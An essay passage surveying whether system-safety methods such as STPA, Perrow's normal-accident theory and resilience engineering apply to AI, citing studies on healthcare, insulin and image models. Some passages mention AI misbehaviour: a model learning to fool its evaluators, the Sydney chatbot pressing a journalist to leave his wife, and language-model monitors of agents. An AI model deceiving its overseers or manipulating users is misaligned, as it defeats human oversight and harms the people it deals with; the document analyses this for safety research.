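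Dobbe thinks that analysts would "naturally" have found such hazards if they had included the human side in their description of the process. That is easier to say after the scandal, because STPA begins with the losses that stakeholders will not accept, and officials intent on catching fraud might have listed lost public money but not wrongful accusations. The families would have listed wrongful accusations at once, and Dobbe does want people in their position to have a say.

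He also warns that it would be naive to think these strategies carry over directly to AI. Software has few physical limits, so developers keep adding functions until nobody fully understands what the program should do. Leveson calls this the curse of flexibility. Dobbe considers large language models a severe example because nobody has managed to state reasonable safety requirements for them.

Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, extends the argument in a reply to the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of general-purpose AI by 96 experts. He objects that the survey equates the reliability of a model's outputs with safety. Facial recognition can work perfectly and still do grave harm when someone uses it to persecute a minority. Weather forecasts are often wrong, but aviation copes with them because new measurements correct them and pilots train for sudden changes.

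The weather example is the better of the two, because facial recognition in the wrong hands is deliberate misuse and is of little help in understanding accidents that arise between parts when no one intends harm. Forecasts show that an unreliable model needs an independent source of information and someone trained to act on it to be safe, and many uses of machine learning have neither.

Dobbe concludes that safety can never lie solely in a model, and that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron. For many safety-critical uses, he recommends simpler models or other solutions. He thus believes that the method applies to AI, but not that it will make every AI system safe. Sometimes the analysis should lead to a decision not to use the model.

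### Old lessons and new dangers

Some researchers who worry mainly about future AI also accept much of this view. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) address existential risks, which could permanently curtail humanity's potential. They call safety an emergent property of a whole system of people and technology, and illustrate this by adapting one of Leveson's control structures.

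Hendrycks and Mazeika object to the demand that safety researchers show exactly which failure their work would prevent. This demand assumes that an accident has a root cause that leads to it through a linear chain of events. In a complex system, effects can also feed back into their causes, and causes can act indirectly. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore want researchers to also consider diffuse factors, such as a company's safety culture, the cost of adding a safety feature, the size of the safety team's budget and the pressure from competitors. For example, more developers will include a safety feature if it is cheaper, even if no one can name a particular accident that it would prevent.

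They do not think that this makes work on the model unnecessary. Three of the four areas of research they recommend concern robustness, monitoring and alignment, meaning work on making AI systems themselves less hazardous. They also measure reliability in "nines". A system that succeeds with probability *p* has

*k* = −log₁₀(1 − *p*)

nines, so 99% is two nines and 99.99% is four, and each extra nine makes failure ten times less likely. Leveson's school distrusts safety arguments built on such probabilities, while Hendrycks and Mazeika use them alongside her ideas.

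In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) mainly argue that AI systems are not so new or so hard to assess that safety work has to start over. They are also dismissive of existential risk, which they think draws attention away from harms in real systems. The title plays on *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 book about the car industry. AUC stands for "area under the curve", a common score for how well a model separates two groups, such as sick and healthy patients.

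Kroll and colleagues draw six lessons from disasters such as Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Organisations underestimate risks, reward the wrong things, rush, suppress bad news, assume that safe components make a safe system, and leave hard decisions to their lowest-ranking staff. Kroll and colleagues find the same habits in AI companies, for example when a developer treats a good benchmark score as proof of safety.

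One of their examples is a US healthcare model that chose patients for extra care, using the cost of a patient's treatment as a measure of how ill the patient was. Its developers had been concerned about bias, but because hospitals and insurers spend less on Black patients with equivalent conditions, the model underestimated how much care those patients needed. A model that predicted costs perfectly would have made the same mistake, because the fault came from the interaction between the choice to predict cost and the unequal spending in the society that produced the data.

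Kroll and colleagues also respond to the objection that a large model is a single component and so has few interactions to analyse. They argue that such a model only packs many components, inputs and human judgements into one. This is probably true, but it partly supports the case against using the analysis, because if the interactions that matter are now inside the model, a control structure that shows the model as one box will not show them.

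Their best evidence that software can be complex, constantly changing and still dependable comes from site reliability engineering, the discipline that keeps large internet services running. Engineers and management agree on an error budget, the amount of failure a service is allowed. For example, a service with a target of 99.9% availability may be down for about 43 minutes in 30 days. Once the service has used up its error budget, the engineers can hold back new features, and a manager who overrules them has to account for that decision afterwards.

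This shows that an organisation can bind itself in advance to put dependability ahead of a launch. It is weaker evidence about safety. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that the discipline aims for the right amount of failure, whereas safety engineers try to avoid a loss altogether. Outages are also frequent and usually reversible, so engineers can learn from hundreds of them, which they can't do with nuclear accidents.

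The disasters in the paper are also better evidence about organisations than about hazard analysis. Kroll and colleagues stress that people often knew about the dangers beforehand and did not act on them. Engineers had warned against launching Challenger in the cold, for example. In cases like that, a better method for finding hazards would have helped only if it had also changed who could stop the launch.

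### Three trials on machine learning systems

Rismani and colleagues tested this view by applying STPA to three machine learning systems, including the sepsis warning system. They followed Leveson and Thomas's handbook and chose systems that worked in different ways, involved people to different degrees and had teams willing to cooperate.

| System | Type of model | Role of people | Main sources of information |
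|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis warning for premature babies, Netherlands | Linear regression, a weighted sum of the inputs | A doctor makes the final decision. | A meeting with a developer and a data scientist, and a published paper |
| Insulin dosing in an artificial pancreas, Canada | Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial which actions earn the most reward | The program sets the doses without a person. | Monthly meetings with two researchers for eight months |
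| Image generation for storyboards | Text-to-image models, which produce pictures from written descriptions | Artists use the model as a tool. | Eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants |

The lead author carried out each analysis, checked the hazards against published research and with experts, and had the co-authors review the results. The researchers drew nine control structures, three for each system.

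The search for unsafe control actions needed the fewest changes. Actions were often unsafe because of their social setting more than their timing, as when a data team chose misleading clinical variables or developers received the wrong safety requirements. The search for loss scenarios also worked well.

Most of the adaptation was in how the researchers defined losses and system boundaries. For the storyboards, the losses included less creativity, less diversity and harm to an artist's reputation. The researchers found it better to start from existing catalogues of algorithmic harms, and from the people affected, than from the traditional list of death, injury and damage.

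People who worked on the systems said they had little insight into what the models had learned and little control over it, so drawing the boundary of the analysis around the model alone was of limited use. The researchers drew boundaries around data collection, model development and model use, where people could make decisions. The insulin system's operation needed a separate boundary because the program itself was in control.

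Because the image models can produce almost anything, "use of the demo" was also too vague for an analyst to judge whether anyone could control a given hazard. So the researchers narrowed the boundary to making and publishing one kind of output, a storyboard. Within that boundary, people can control what they type, which images a filter blocks and what they publish. This made the analysis possible, but only for storyboards.

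They also let a component's role depend on how an organisation uses it, as with the sepsis alert. They added loss scenarios for models whose abilities change after retraining, an update or wider use. The traditional method does not usually cover such changes, because it assumes that a system's capabilities stay fixed.

The study gives good evidence that analysts can carry out the steps on machine learning systems. Its three cases give less evidence about opaque systems, because they include a linear regression, whose weights anyone can read. No comparison group used another method, and the person who did the analyses also developed the adapted guideline. Rismani and colleagues say that the results depend on the analyst's values and choices, and that describing everything as control and feedback misses some of how people work together. None of the systems was an agent, a program that plans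 and carries out tasks over many steps.

### From single products to AI developers

Barrett and colleagues address more capable AI with a table of prompts for analysts. They go through each part of a simple control loop, in which people control a process that contains an AI model, and ask which characteristics of AI could cause people to lose control. For example, the people in charge may lack adequate safety constraints because AI has developed faster than regulation. An analyst working on a particular system can use the table in STPA's fourth step.

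They tried the table on an invented intelligence agency that uses AI agents. They leave out the layers of management and regulation above the controller, interactions between several AI agents, and cases where the controller is itself an AI. They do not claim that the prompts are complete, and leave open whether the approach would work for AI more capable than people.

Barrett and colleagues argue that trying to draw a control structure is useful even if nobody could control such an AI, because the attempt could show designers that the system is uncontrollable and that they should not build it. This would work only if the diagram revealed the problem, and it might not, because an analyst can draw a control arrow from a person to an AI whether or not the AI would obey.

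*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) reports that STPA can identify causal factors that less structured analyses may miss.

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) study the company that develops an AI rather than the AI itself. They imagine a typical developer of advanced AI whose staff use agents to write code. They describe how such a company says it governs these agents, drawing on risk reports, laws and the safety frameworks published by companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They then apply three methods to this imaginary developer.

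The three methods are STPA, STECA (System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis) and FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method). STECA comes from the same school as STPA and is meant for systems that exist only as a written concept. The analyst lists who controls what and records each place where the documents leave out a controller, a responsibility or a piece of feedback. FRAM deals with ordinary variations in people's work that together cause problems although nothing has failed.

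With STECA, Carlucci and colleagues found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies in the published governance. Four control actions had no named owner:

- keeping the policy on access up to date
- assessing catastrophic risks and producing quarterly summaries
- pausing, restricting or rerouting the use of AI
- reporting incidents

The assessments and summaries correspond to legal obligations, so outsiders should be able to check who is responsible for them. The documents describe several technical restrictions on the agents without identifying who writes and revises the rules behind them. They give a named controller the authority to expand the use of an AI system, but name nobody with the authority to reduce it.

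These are gaps in what companies publish. Carlucci and colleagues note that a company may well have someone in charge of each task and not mention it. They worked without internal data, did not rank the hazards by importance, and accept that other analysts could have drawn a different control structure.

They also used language models to suggest and group some of the loss scenarios, and warn that this may have skewed the selection. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool of this kind and treats the language model as one of the tool's controllers. The hazards it lists include instructions that change between runs, and two documents produced by different versions of the model without anyone noticing. A human analyst can be inconsistent too, but a model can also be replaced by a slightly different version under the same name.

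Carlucci and colleagues conclude that the methods work for advanced AI, since all three produced findings that a study of the model alone would have missed. For the governance gaps, this is true almost by definition, because no test of a model could reveal that nobody is responsible for reporting incidents. It would be fairer to compare the methods with an ordinary audit of the company, which might have found the same gaps.

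The gaps would also be just as serious at a chemical plant. This supports the view that the method applies to companies that develop AI, because the analysts could use it there unchanged. But it provides little evidence about whether the method works for the new part, the AI agents, because most of these findings would be the same if the agents were ordinary software.

The agents were difficult to analyse with FRAM, which treats technology as varying little and people as varying more. An agent fits neither category, so Carlucci and colleagues had to set that assumption aside, and they suggest extending the method. They could use STPA unchanged because a controller in its diagrams can be a person, a program or an organisation. For the same reason, they could not have learned from standard STPA how an agent differs from all three.

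## The view that complex, tightly coupled systems have accidents no analysis can foresee

The trials of STPA on machine learning systems could not establish that the analysts had found every hazard. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that in some systems nobody can find them all. In such systems, small failures combine in ways the designers did not anticipate, and the trouble spreads before the operators understand it. He called these accidents normal, even if they are rare, because they come from the nature of the system.

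### Three Mile Island

Perrow built his theory on an accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. He wrote a paper for the President's Commission on the accident and published an article, *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981). He found no coherent theory of accidents in engineering or social science, so he set out his own in *Normal Accidents* (1984).

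A reactor of this type heats water under high pressure, and that water heats a second circuit, which drives the turbine. Early that morning, the pumps feeding the second circuit stopped. Backup pumps started, but closed valves blocked their water. The reactor could no longer shed its heat, so its pressure rose until a relief valve opened. The valve should soon have closed, but it stuck open, and cooling water drained out through it. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed, because the light showed the command sent to the valve rather than its actual position.

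The operators judged how much water the reactor held from the level in a connected tank. Steam in the reactor was pushing water up into that tank, so the level looked high while the core was running dry. The operators cut back the emergency water supply, as they had been trained to do, which made things worse. More than half of the core melted. About two hours into the accident, someone who had just arrived worked out what was wrong. Perrow believes that without that insight, the whole core could have melted and released a great deal of radioactivity.

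Perrow's encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* describes four failures. Three had happened before, and the fourth involved a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of them on its own.

In STAMP's terms, misleading feedback had given the operators a wrong process model. An analyst using STPA is supposed to ask how a controller could come to believe that a valve has closed when it hasn't. That is the right question about the light, but predicting how the light would combine with three other faults is much harder.

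### Interactions and coupling

Perrow describes systems by two properties, the first of which is how their parts interact. On an assembly line, interactions are linear, and a failure in the middle will not combine unexpectedly with another near the end. In an interactively complex system, parts affect one another outside the main sequence. A chemical plant may use waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier one, so a fault can travel back up the process. Indirect readings, like those of the water level at Three Mile Island, make such interactions harder to understand.

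The second property is coupling. In a tightly coupled system, the steps have to follow a fixed order without delay, and there is little slack in supplies, equipment or staff. A university is loosely coupled, since it can find another lecturer for an absent one or reverse a bad decision next term. Perrow puts the two properties on a chart with four cells:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
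|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, aircraft, chemical plants, space missions |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, post offices | Universities, research firms |

Normal accidents occur mainly in systems in the top right cell, where complexity causes unexpected failures and tight coupling leaves no time to deal with them. A dam burst can kill thousands of people, but engineers can understand why it happened.

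Complex, tightly coupled systems are also hard to organise. Tight coupling leaves no time for discussion, so it requires central control by the top of the organisation, which alone sees the whole system. But complexity also requires local control, because only the operators on the spot can make sense of a strange combination of small failures. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), which applies the theory to AI, concludes that large organisations will stay prone to normal accidents because they can't be centralised and decentralised at once. For systems that could cause a catastrophe, Perrow recommends abandoning them, shrinking them, or redesigning them with simpler interactions and more slack.

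### Counting the combinations

Some arithmetic shows why engineers can't simply list the interactions. A system with 50 parts has

50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225

pairs of parts. At ten minutes a pair, an engineer could check them all in about five working weeks. But Three Mile Island took four failures together, and 50 parts form 230,300 groups of four, which would take the same engineer more than 20 years. The number of groups of any size is about

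2⁵⁰ ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁵

A computer checking a million groups a second would take about 36 years, and the check would still leave out the order and timing of events.

Adding a 51st part, such as another alarm, creates 50 new pairs and doubles the number of possible groups of parts. This is why Perrow distrusts added safeguards. The publisher's summary of the updated edition of *Normal Accidents* gives the example of Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped produce the meltdown. Most of the new groups will be harmless because most parts of a real plant can't affect one another, and an alarm may still prevent far more accidents than it causes.

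There are too many combinations of failures to search by starting from the parts and working upwards. STPA starts instead from hazards, such as water no longer covering a reactor's core. Every combination of failures that drains the reactor ends in that state, so an analyst can require that operators always be able to tell whether the core is covered, without knowing which valves might stick. At Three Mile Island, no instrument directly measured whether the core was covered, so this requirement would have been relevant even if nobody had foreseen the accident.

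Some design changes physically prevent a whole class of combinations. *System safety* (2018) describes storing radioactive solutions in containers whose shape or position keeps the solutions apart, which makes an accidental chain reaction virtually impossible whatever mistakes people make.

Analysts face a smaller version of the counting problem when they ask how a constraint might fail. The new water-level instrument needs power, maintenance and someone to read it, and each of these can interact with the rest of the plant. As with the insulin pump, the approach also works best where a simple measurement can reveal the danger.

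### Normal accidents in AI

Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, argues that many uses of AI may be even more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power. People can't see how a neural network reaches its output, and programs that trade shares or fight cyberattacks interact faster than anyone can intervene. Monitoring software and automatic shutdowns add parts that can fail without anyone noticing, and operators who trust them may take more risks. Maas also worries that nobody knows what a near miss looks like in some AI systems, so there may be few warnings before a serious accident.

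He mostly advises adding slack. Regulators could limit an AI's speed and autonomy outside its intended environment, and encourage variety among systems so that one flaw does not make them all fail. He doubts that keeping a person in the loop is enough, because that person may serve mainly to take the blame.

Maas made an exception for tools such as those that advise courts on sentencing, because human institutions act on their output slowly and have time to spot errors. That exception covered much of the AI in use in 2018, but it covers less now that companies let AI agents write code and carry out tasks directly.

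Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, add two properties to Perrow's list. One is availability, since almost anyone can download a model but very few can build a reactor. The other is incompleteness, meaning that models have limited accuracy and often do worse on unfamiliar data. Their discussion of incompleteness draws partly on Chan's workshop paper *Loss of Control* (2021), which also applied Perrow's theory to AI. Chan's warning about unfamiliar data still applies, because developers can't train a model on every situation it will encounter.

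One of their examples is machine translation. Older systems passed a sentence through several programs, and engineers could check the output of each. A single network now does the whole job, so there are fewer parts to diagram and fewer places to catch a mistake. They also cite the 175 billion parameters of the language model GPT-3 as a sign of complexity, but that is a measure of size. Perrow was concerned with unexpected interactions, and a parameter count is weak evidence of those.

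They wrote that AI models were not tightly coupled because few systems connected one model to another, but this description was soon out of date. *Normal accidents, artificial life, and meaningful human control*, a short commentary on their paper, pointed out that OpenAI had begun to support plug-ins. Agents now routinely call other programs and models. Bianchi and colleagues suggest loosening the coupling in a car that takes spoken orders by adding a screen that asks the driver to confirm each operation. That would be tedious with an agent that takes hundreds of steps an hour, and people would probably start confirming without reading.

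In *Complex Systems Are Hard to Control*, Steinhardt (2023) treats the network itself as a complex adaptive system, whose many parts adjust to one another and to their surroundings, so that attempts to control it have side effects. For example, a new road built to relieve congestion may attract so many drivers that traffic gets worse. Similarly, a model trained under careless human evaluators may learn to fool them, and then get better at it as the evaluators improve. Steinhardt therefore recommends starting with high-quality oversight. He also recommends using a variety of models, training them to stop pursuing a goal after a certain point, and not building some systems at all.

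He criticises engineering that depends on reliability, modularity and redundancy. Leveson also criticises dependence on reliability and redundancy, so the essay is a weak argument against STPA. It does raise a problem for any analysis done only once, because a safety constraint can change the behaviour of whatever it constrains. For example, sepsis alerts can lead doctors to order tests later.

A reader commenting on the essay calls its thesis partly circular, because people tend to call a system complex when they find it hard to understand. The reader also objects that most of the examples describe a single attempt at control, although a city or a central bank can learn from its first attempt and try again. This second objection is a good one where the first mistake is survivable.

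Steinhardt wrote in 2023 that resistance to change and emergent goals were not yet commonplace in neural networks. One of his few examples was the chatbot Sydney, which tried to persuade a journalist to leave his wife. Developers have since trained models to pursue goals over many steps and marketed this as a feature, so goal-directed behaviour no longer has to arise unexpectedly.

### Preparing for what nobody foresaw

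Resilience engineering assumes that foresight will always be incomplete. Its best-known proponents, who include Sidney Dekker, Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, want organisations to build the capacity to adapt, so that people can cope with events that no analyst foresaw. Hollnagel's version, called Safety-II, studies how things go right on ordinary days as well as how they go wrong.

In the talk *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, Woods (2025) discusses the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1950 warning that a literal-minded machine can't detect when its model of the world is wrong. Woods expects the consequences to grow as people delegate more authority to software. He also points to the outage at Amazon's cloud service on 20 October 2025, in which a breakdown in one layer disabled many seemingly unrelated services.

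His main evidence is Rayo and colleagues' re-analysis of 18 aviation incidents and accidents. Automated systems sometimes masked one another's misbehaviour from the crew. When one system compensated for another, it could put the aircraft in an unusual state that was even harder to recover from. Links between systems could also turn a designed backup into a single point of failure. Crews were central to resolving these problems, usually by reconfiguring the automation, and often had little time to work out what it was doing.

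The study covers only cases in which something went wrong, so a general complaint of Perrow's applies to it. He says that investigators blame the conditions they find after an accident, but nobody checks the plants that had the same conditions and no accident. The 18 cases therefore show how automation can contribute to an accident, but not how often it does so or how many accidents it prevents.

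Woods recommends displays that show what each agent will do next, and tests of how people and agents work together when something disrupts them. He also wants every agent and team to keep spare capacity and to start adapting before becoming overloaded. An analyst could include much of this in an STPA analysis, for example by requiring a ward to keep one doctor free to respond to alerts. But STPA can't determine how much spare capacity is enough for an event that nobody has described.

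Leveson attacks Hollnagel's version in *Safety-III*. Hollnagel says conventional safety work assumes that designers can foresee everything that can go wrong. Leveson replies that in 40 years she has never met an engineer who believed this, and that engineers call what they miss "unknown unknowns". She calls Safety-II a giant step backwards because it depends almost entirely on the skill of human operators, and says that industries with similar practices have had many accidents and usually blamed the operators. She wants designers to build resilience into the whole system. Her criticism applies less to Woods's proposals for AI agents, since most of them concern the design of the software and how it works with people.

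### Leveson's reply to Perrow

In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) agree with Perrow that complex systems are likely to have more accidents, because nobody can plan for every interaction. But they deny that this makes accidents inevitable in any particular industry.

They first object that Perrow's chart places nuclear weapons and aircraft in the dangerous cell, even though no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in more than 60 years and commercial aviation has a very low accident rate. They add that Perrow ranks manufacturing as safe although refineries and chemical plants have many accidents. This last example is wrong, because Perrow puts chemical plants in the dangerous cell.

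A better objection is that Perrow classifies whole industries, while engineers decide how complex and how tightly coupled each design will be. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers divided the sky into sectors with limited handovers between them, and kept enough distance between aircraft for a controller to correct a mistake. Designers of machine learning systems have the same choice. A hospital whose model suggests a dose and waits for a pharmacist has more time to catch a mistake than one whose model runs the pump. However, Leveson and colleagues acknowledge that loosely coupled designs are often less efficient.

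Leveson and colleagues also answer Perrow's argument that safeguards add complexity. They agree with him about redundancy, but say it is among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe. Engineers can instead replace a toxic material with a harmless one, remove unnecessary functions, or use plugs that fit only the correct socket. These changes can reduce the number of interactions in a system. Leveson and colleagues also recommend interlocks, but these deserve more caution, because the Tu-204 accident began when the interlock on the plane's thrust reversers interacted with a soft landing.

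### Organisations with few accidents

Researchers led by Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts answered Perrow differently. They studied dangerous operations with very good safety records, such as air traffic control and aircraft carriers, and called them high-reliability organisations. They attributed these records to habits such as constant attention to small problems and respect for the expertise of front-line staff. On an aircraft carrier, for example, even the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing.

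Leveson and colleagues think this rule works because calling off a landing at sea almost always leads to a safe state. A pilot who abandons a landing at a busy airport can't see everything happening there, and may fly into the path of an aircraft taking off from another runway. They also object that researchers who select organisations for their good records can't tell whether the habits they observe caused those records.

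The organisations in these studies had nearly complete technical knowledge of their operations, and their technology changed slowly. Companies that develop machine learning lack both advantages, because they can't fully explain their models and they replace them often.

A stronger example is SUBSAFE, the programme the US Navy created after the submarine *Thresher* sank in April 1963 with 129 people on board. By the Navy's count, it lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, or about one every three years. It has lost one since then, the *Scorpion* in 1968, which did not have SUBSAFE certification. Leveson and colleagues report that in the programme's first 45 years, no submarine was lost because its hull failed to keep water out. Many of the earlier losses involved far more primitive boats, so the comparison overstates the programme's effect, but the record is still remarkable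 for such a complex machine.

SUBSAFE has succeeded partly because its scope is narrow. It covers the watertightness of the hull and the systems a crew needs to recover from flooding, and leaves other dangers to ordinary safety engineering. Flooding also ruins any mission, so safety rarely conflicts with the Navy's other goals. Leveson and colleagues warn that a company under commercial pressure might not get the same results by copying the programme. SUBSAFE's record supports the argument for starting from hazards, since the Navy has controlled one hazard for decades without having to predict every way a submarine's parts might interact.

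### Whether Perrow's claim can be tested

Perrow says that system accidents are inevitable but may be rare, which makes his claim compatible with almost any safety record. Suppose that each of 400 reactors has a 1 in 10,000 chance of such an accident every year. The chance of at least one accident somewhere within 40 years, or 16,000 reactor-years, is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 80%

For any single reactor, the chance over the same period is about 0.4%. Perrow could therefore reasonably call an accident in this industry normal, even though the manager of one plant could reasonably expect never to see one.

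People who use the theory also disagree about which accidents it explains. Bianchi and colleagues write that Chernobyl unfolded very much as Perrow had outlined, and Maas lists the loss of the space shuttle Challenger among the disasters researchers have used the theory to understand. But Perrow himself says neither was a true system accident, because designers, managers and workers had made large, avoidable mistakes. He says the same of the Bhopal gas leak and the Exxon Valdez oil spill.

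In a footnote that Leveson and colleagues quote, Perrow admits that he may have judged some systems to be complex or tightly coupled partly because they had many accidents. They also point out that he defines a system accident as one caused by interactions that nobody anticipated. If an analyst anticipates the interactions, the accident counts as a component failure accident, Perrow's other category. The claim that no analysis can foresee a system accident is therefore true by definition and gives no information about how many accidents an analyst could prevent.

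A researcher can avoid the circularity by measuring complexity and coupling in each plant's design first and comparing accident rates afterwards. Perrow reports that Wolf and Berniker (1999) did this for chemical plants and found support for the theory. Their result is evidence about whether complex plants have more accidents. Testing whether anyone could have foreseen those accidents would require analysts to study the plants without knowing what had happened there.

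Perrow revised his views after 2000, when many people had feared that a date error would make computers fail all over the world. Some did fail, but the failures stayed isolated, and he concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many people had thought. However, engineers had spent years repairing the software in advance, which may also explain why the failures stayed isolated.

He also thinks that preventable component failures cause far more accidents than unforeseeable interactions do. If he is right, hazard analysis can still prevent most accidents, even in complex, tightly coupled systems. The remaining accidents matter most where even one would be intolerable. In those cases he advises loosening, shrinking or abandoning the system, which doesn't require predicting how an accident would happen.

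## The view that a neural network is the wrong kind of thing to analyse this way

Perrow's doubts apply to any complex, tightly coupled plant, whatever parts it contains. Some AI safety researchers object specifically to applying this kind of analysis to neural networks. They may accept that Leveson's ideas suit the hospitals, companies and governments that use AI, but doubt that her method can help make the network itself behave well. Some of their reasons count against STPA much more than others.

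### Levels inside a network

Systems theory, on which Leveson built STAMP, describes a complex system as a stack of levels, each with its own vocabulary. In his 2020 summary of *Engineering a Safer World*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gives the example of a company that adds captions to its videos because of government regulation. The engineer who does the work might say she did it because she already knew the code. Both explanations are true, but they belong to different levels. A higher level controls a lower one by limiting what it may do, for example when a company makes all its employees take a training course.

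Shah places society in Leveson's class of organized complexity, so he expects safety constraints and controllers to be useful for deciding how society should handle AI. For example, a constraint might require AI systems to report potentially important inventions to a committee. He thinks these ideas help much less with technical alignment, which for him means getting an AI to try to do what its operator wants. In that field, researchers often study a single neural network, which he calls fairly unitary. A network does have levels of a kind. In an image classifier, early layers detect edges and later layers detect things like dogs' faces. But Shah says researchers have no vocabulary for such levels in advanced AI, and no way to control the middle ones.

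An analyst can still apply STPA to a system that contains a network by drawing the network as one box. But STPA doesn't cover how to train the network to satisfy a constraint that the rest of the system can't enforce. For example, a pump can't recognise the bedtime insulin dose as dangerous, so the network has to satisfy that constraint by itself. Shah sees the two kinds of work as complementary, because if researchers could reliably make an AI try to do what its operator wants, society could use that to help enforce whatever other constraints it chose.

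Products have also changed since Shah wrote, and a developer may now combine several models with search tools, databases and programs that the models can run. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that it is now common for one language model to monitor another working as an agent. The monitor reviews the agent's actions, its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works) or both, so that it can block an action before it does harm. In STPA's terms, the monitor is a controller, blocking is a control action, and the agent's text is feedback. Engineers chose these levels of control and can describe and change them, so an analyst can ask what happens if the monitor blocks an action too late or never receives part of the text.

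The levels inside each network are still poorly understood. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) describes how far one group of interpretability researchers has got in explaining how very small networks work internally. The group trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to perform simple algorithmic tasks. The largest network they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They also put substantial effort into one with 432 but failed to understand it fully. The language model GPT-3, from 2020, has more than five billion times as many parameters as the 32-parameter network.

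Other researchers settled for understanding parts of much larger models. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a layman's guide to the field, describes how they began mapping combinations of neurons to concepts in 2023. The maps later disappointed them because teams that mapped the same model got different results, and a combination that seemed to mean "God" might also respond to any vaguely religious text. A safety engineer would have trouble using such a map, because a constraint on "God" would also restrict much else.

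Two of the leading teams have since changed their approach. Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. A year later, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported a similar shift at Anthropic, whose team had found it difficult to give a complete account of a model's mechanisms. The team has had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses such tools in its monitoring, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

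Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, is much more hopeful. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), he argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of what he calls neuron poles have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, calls Cammarata's work good but warns that the 90% and 1.7% figures measure different things. He does not expect the work to solve interpretability soon.

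Even if he is right, knowing what each neuron does is more like having a parts list than a description of levels. The investigators of the Tu-204 accident knew what every switch and lock in the reverser system did, but the problem was a loop that ran through them. Cammarata also studies how neurons connect, so his approach may eventually reveal such loops in networks. But Shah asked for both a vocabulary for the inner levels and a way to control them, and the audit mostly concerns the vocabulary.

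Interpretability tools can be useful in a hazard analysis even if they fall far short of explaining the whole network. A tool that gives a rough reading of what a model is working on is a sensor, and controllers have always had to use imperfect sensors. The analyst can draw another feedback arrow, from the inside of the model to the people or programs monitoring it, and then ask what would happen if the reading were wrong.

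### Specifications and prohibitions

Shah read Leveson's book on the recommendation of Joshua Achiam, who later became OpenAI's head of mission alignment. In Twitter posts in 2021 and 2022, Achiam called the wholesale rejection of other professions' safety practices one of the dumbest mistakes that very smart people had ever made. He wanted AI developers to write a specification, which he pictured as hundreds of pages of specific behaviours and error tolerances for each area of use.

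Steven Byrnes quotes these posts in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* and explains why he disagrees. He uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI as capable as the most capable people. Before turning to AI safety in 2021, he was a physicist at an engineering firm, where colleagues built guidance systems for nuclear missiles and a sensor package for a probe that flew into the sun's corona. He says he is not really an expert on such engineering, but he saw how it worked from day to day.

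By his account, the engineers know exactly what their device should do in every situation they care about, and what temperatures, vibrations and other conditions it will face. They understand it well enough to predict its performance from the tolerances of its components, and they test it, taking many measurements to compare with those predictions. A mismatch means their understanding has left something out. They also follow tedious checking procedures, and they need an organisation that takes faults and near misses seriously.

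Byrnes doesn't think anyone could specify in advance what an AGI that founds and runs a company should do. A sensor's specification can require it to output a measurement every so many milliseconds, with no more than a stated amount of noise. Nobody could have written comparable instructions for Jeff Bezos when he started Amazon in 1994, because Amazon's later cloud computing business did not exist even as an idea. An AGI in his position would be valuable because it could do things nobody had thought of, so its owners could not specify those things in advance.

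Byrnes still considers these practices the bare minimum for a task that has to succeed the first time. The solar probe's instruments had to work when they first entered the corona, and he thinks an AGI will have to behave well the first time it has a chance to take power irreversibly. Since nobody knows how to apply the practices to an AGI, he thinks researchers need to find out, perhaps by specifying the AI's motives instead of its actions. He also doubts that any AI company has the culture, the time or even the desire to do such work.

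Much of this concerns reliability engineering. STPA begins instead with losses and hazards, which can be identified without a full account of what the system should do. One commenter on the essay makes this point and names Leveson's methods. The designers of an outdoor device that lightning would destroy can treat "outside during a thunderstorm" as a state that the design must prevent, without specifying everything the device does. Similarly, the owners of a company run by an AGI can't list the right business decisions for the next ten years, but they can decide today that nobody should lose the ability to shut the AI down.

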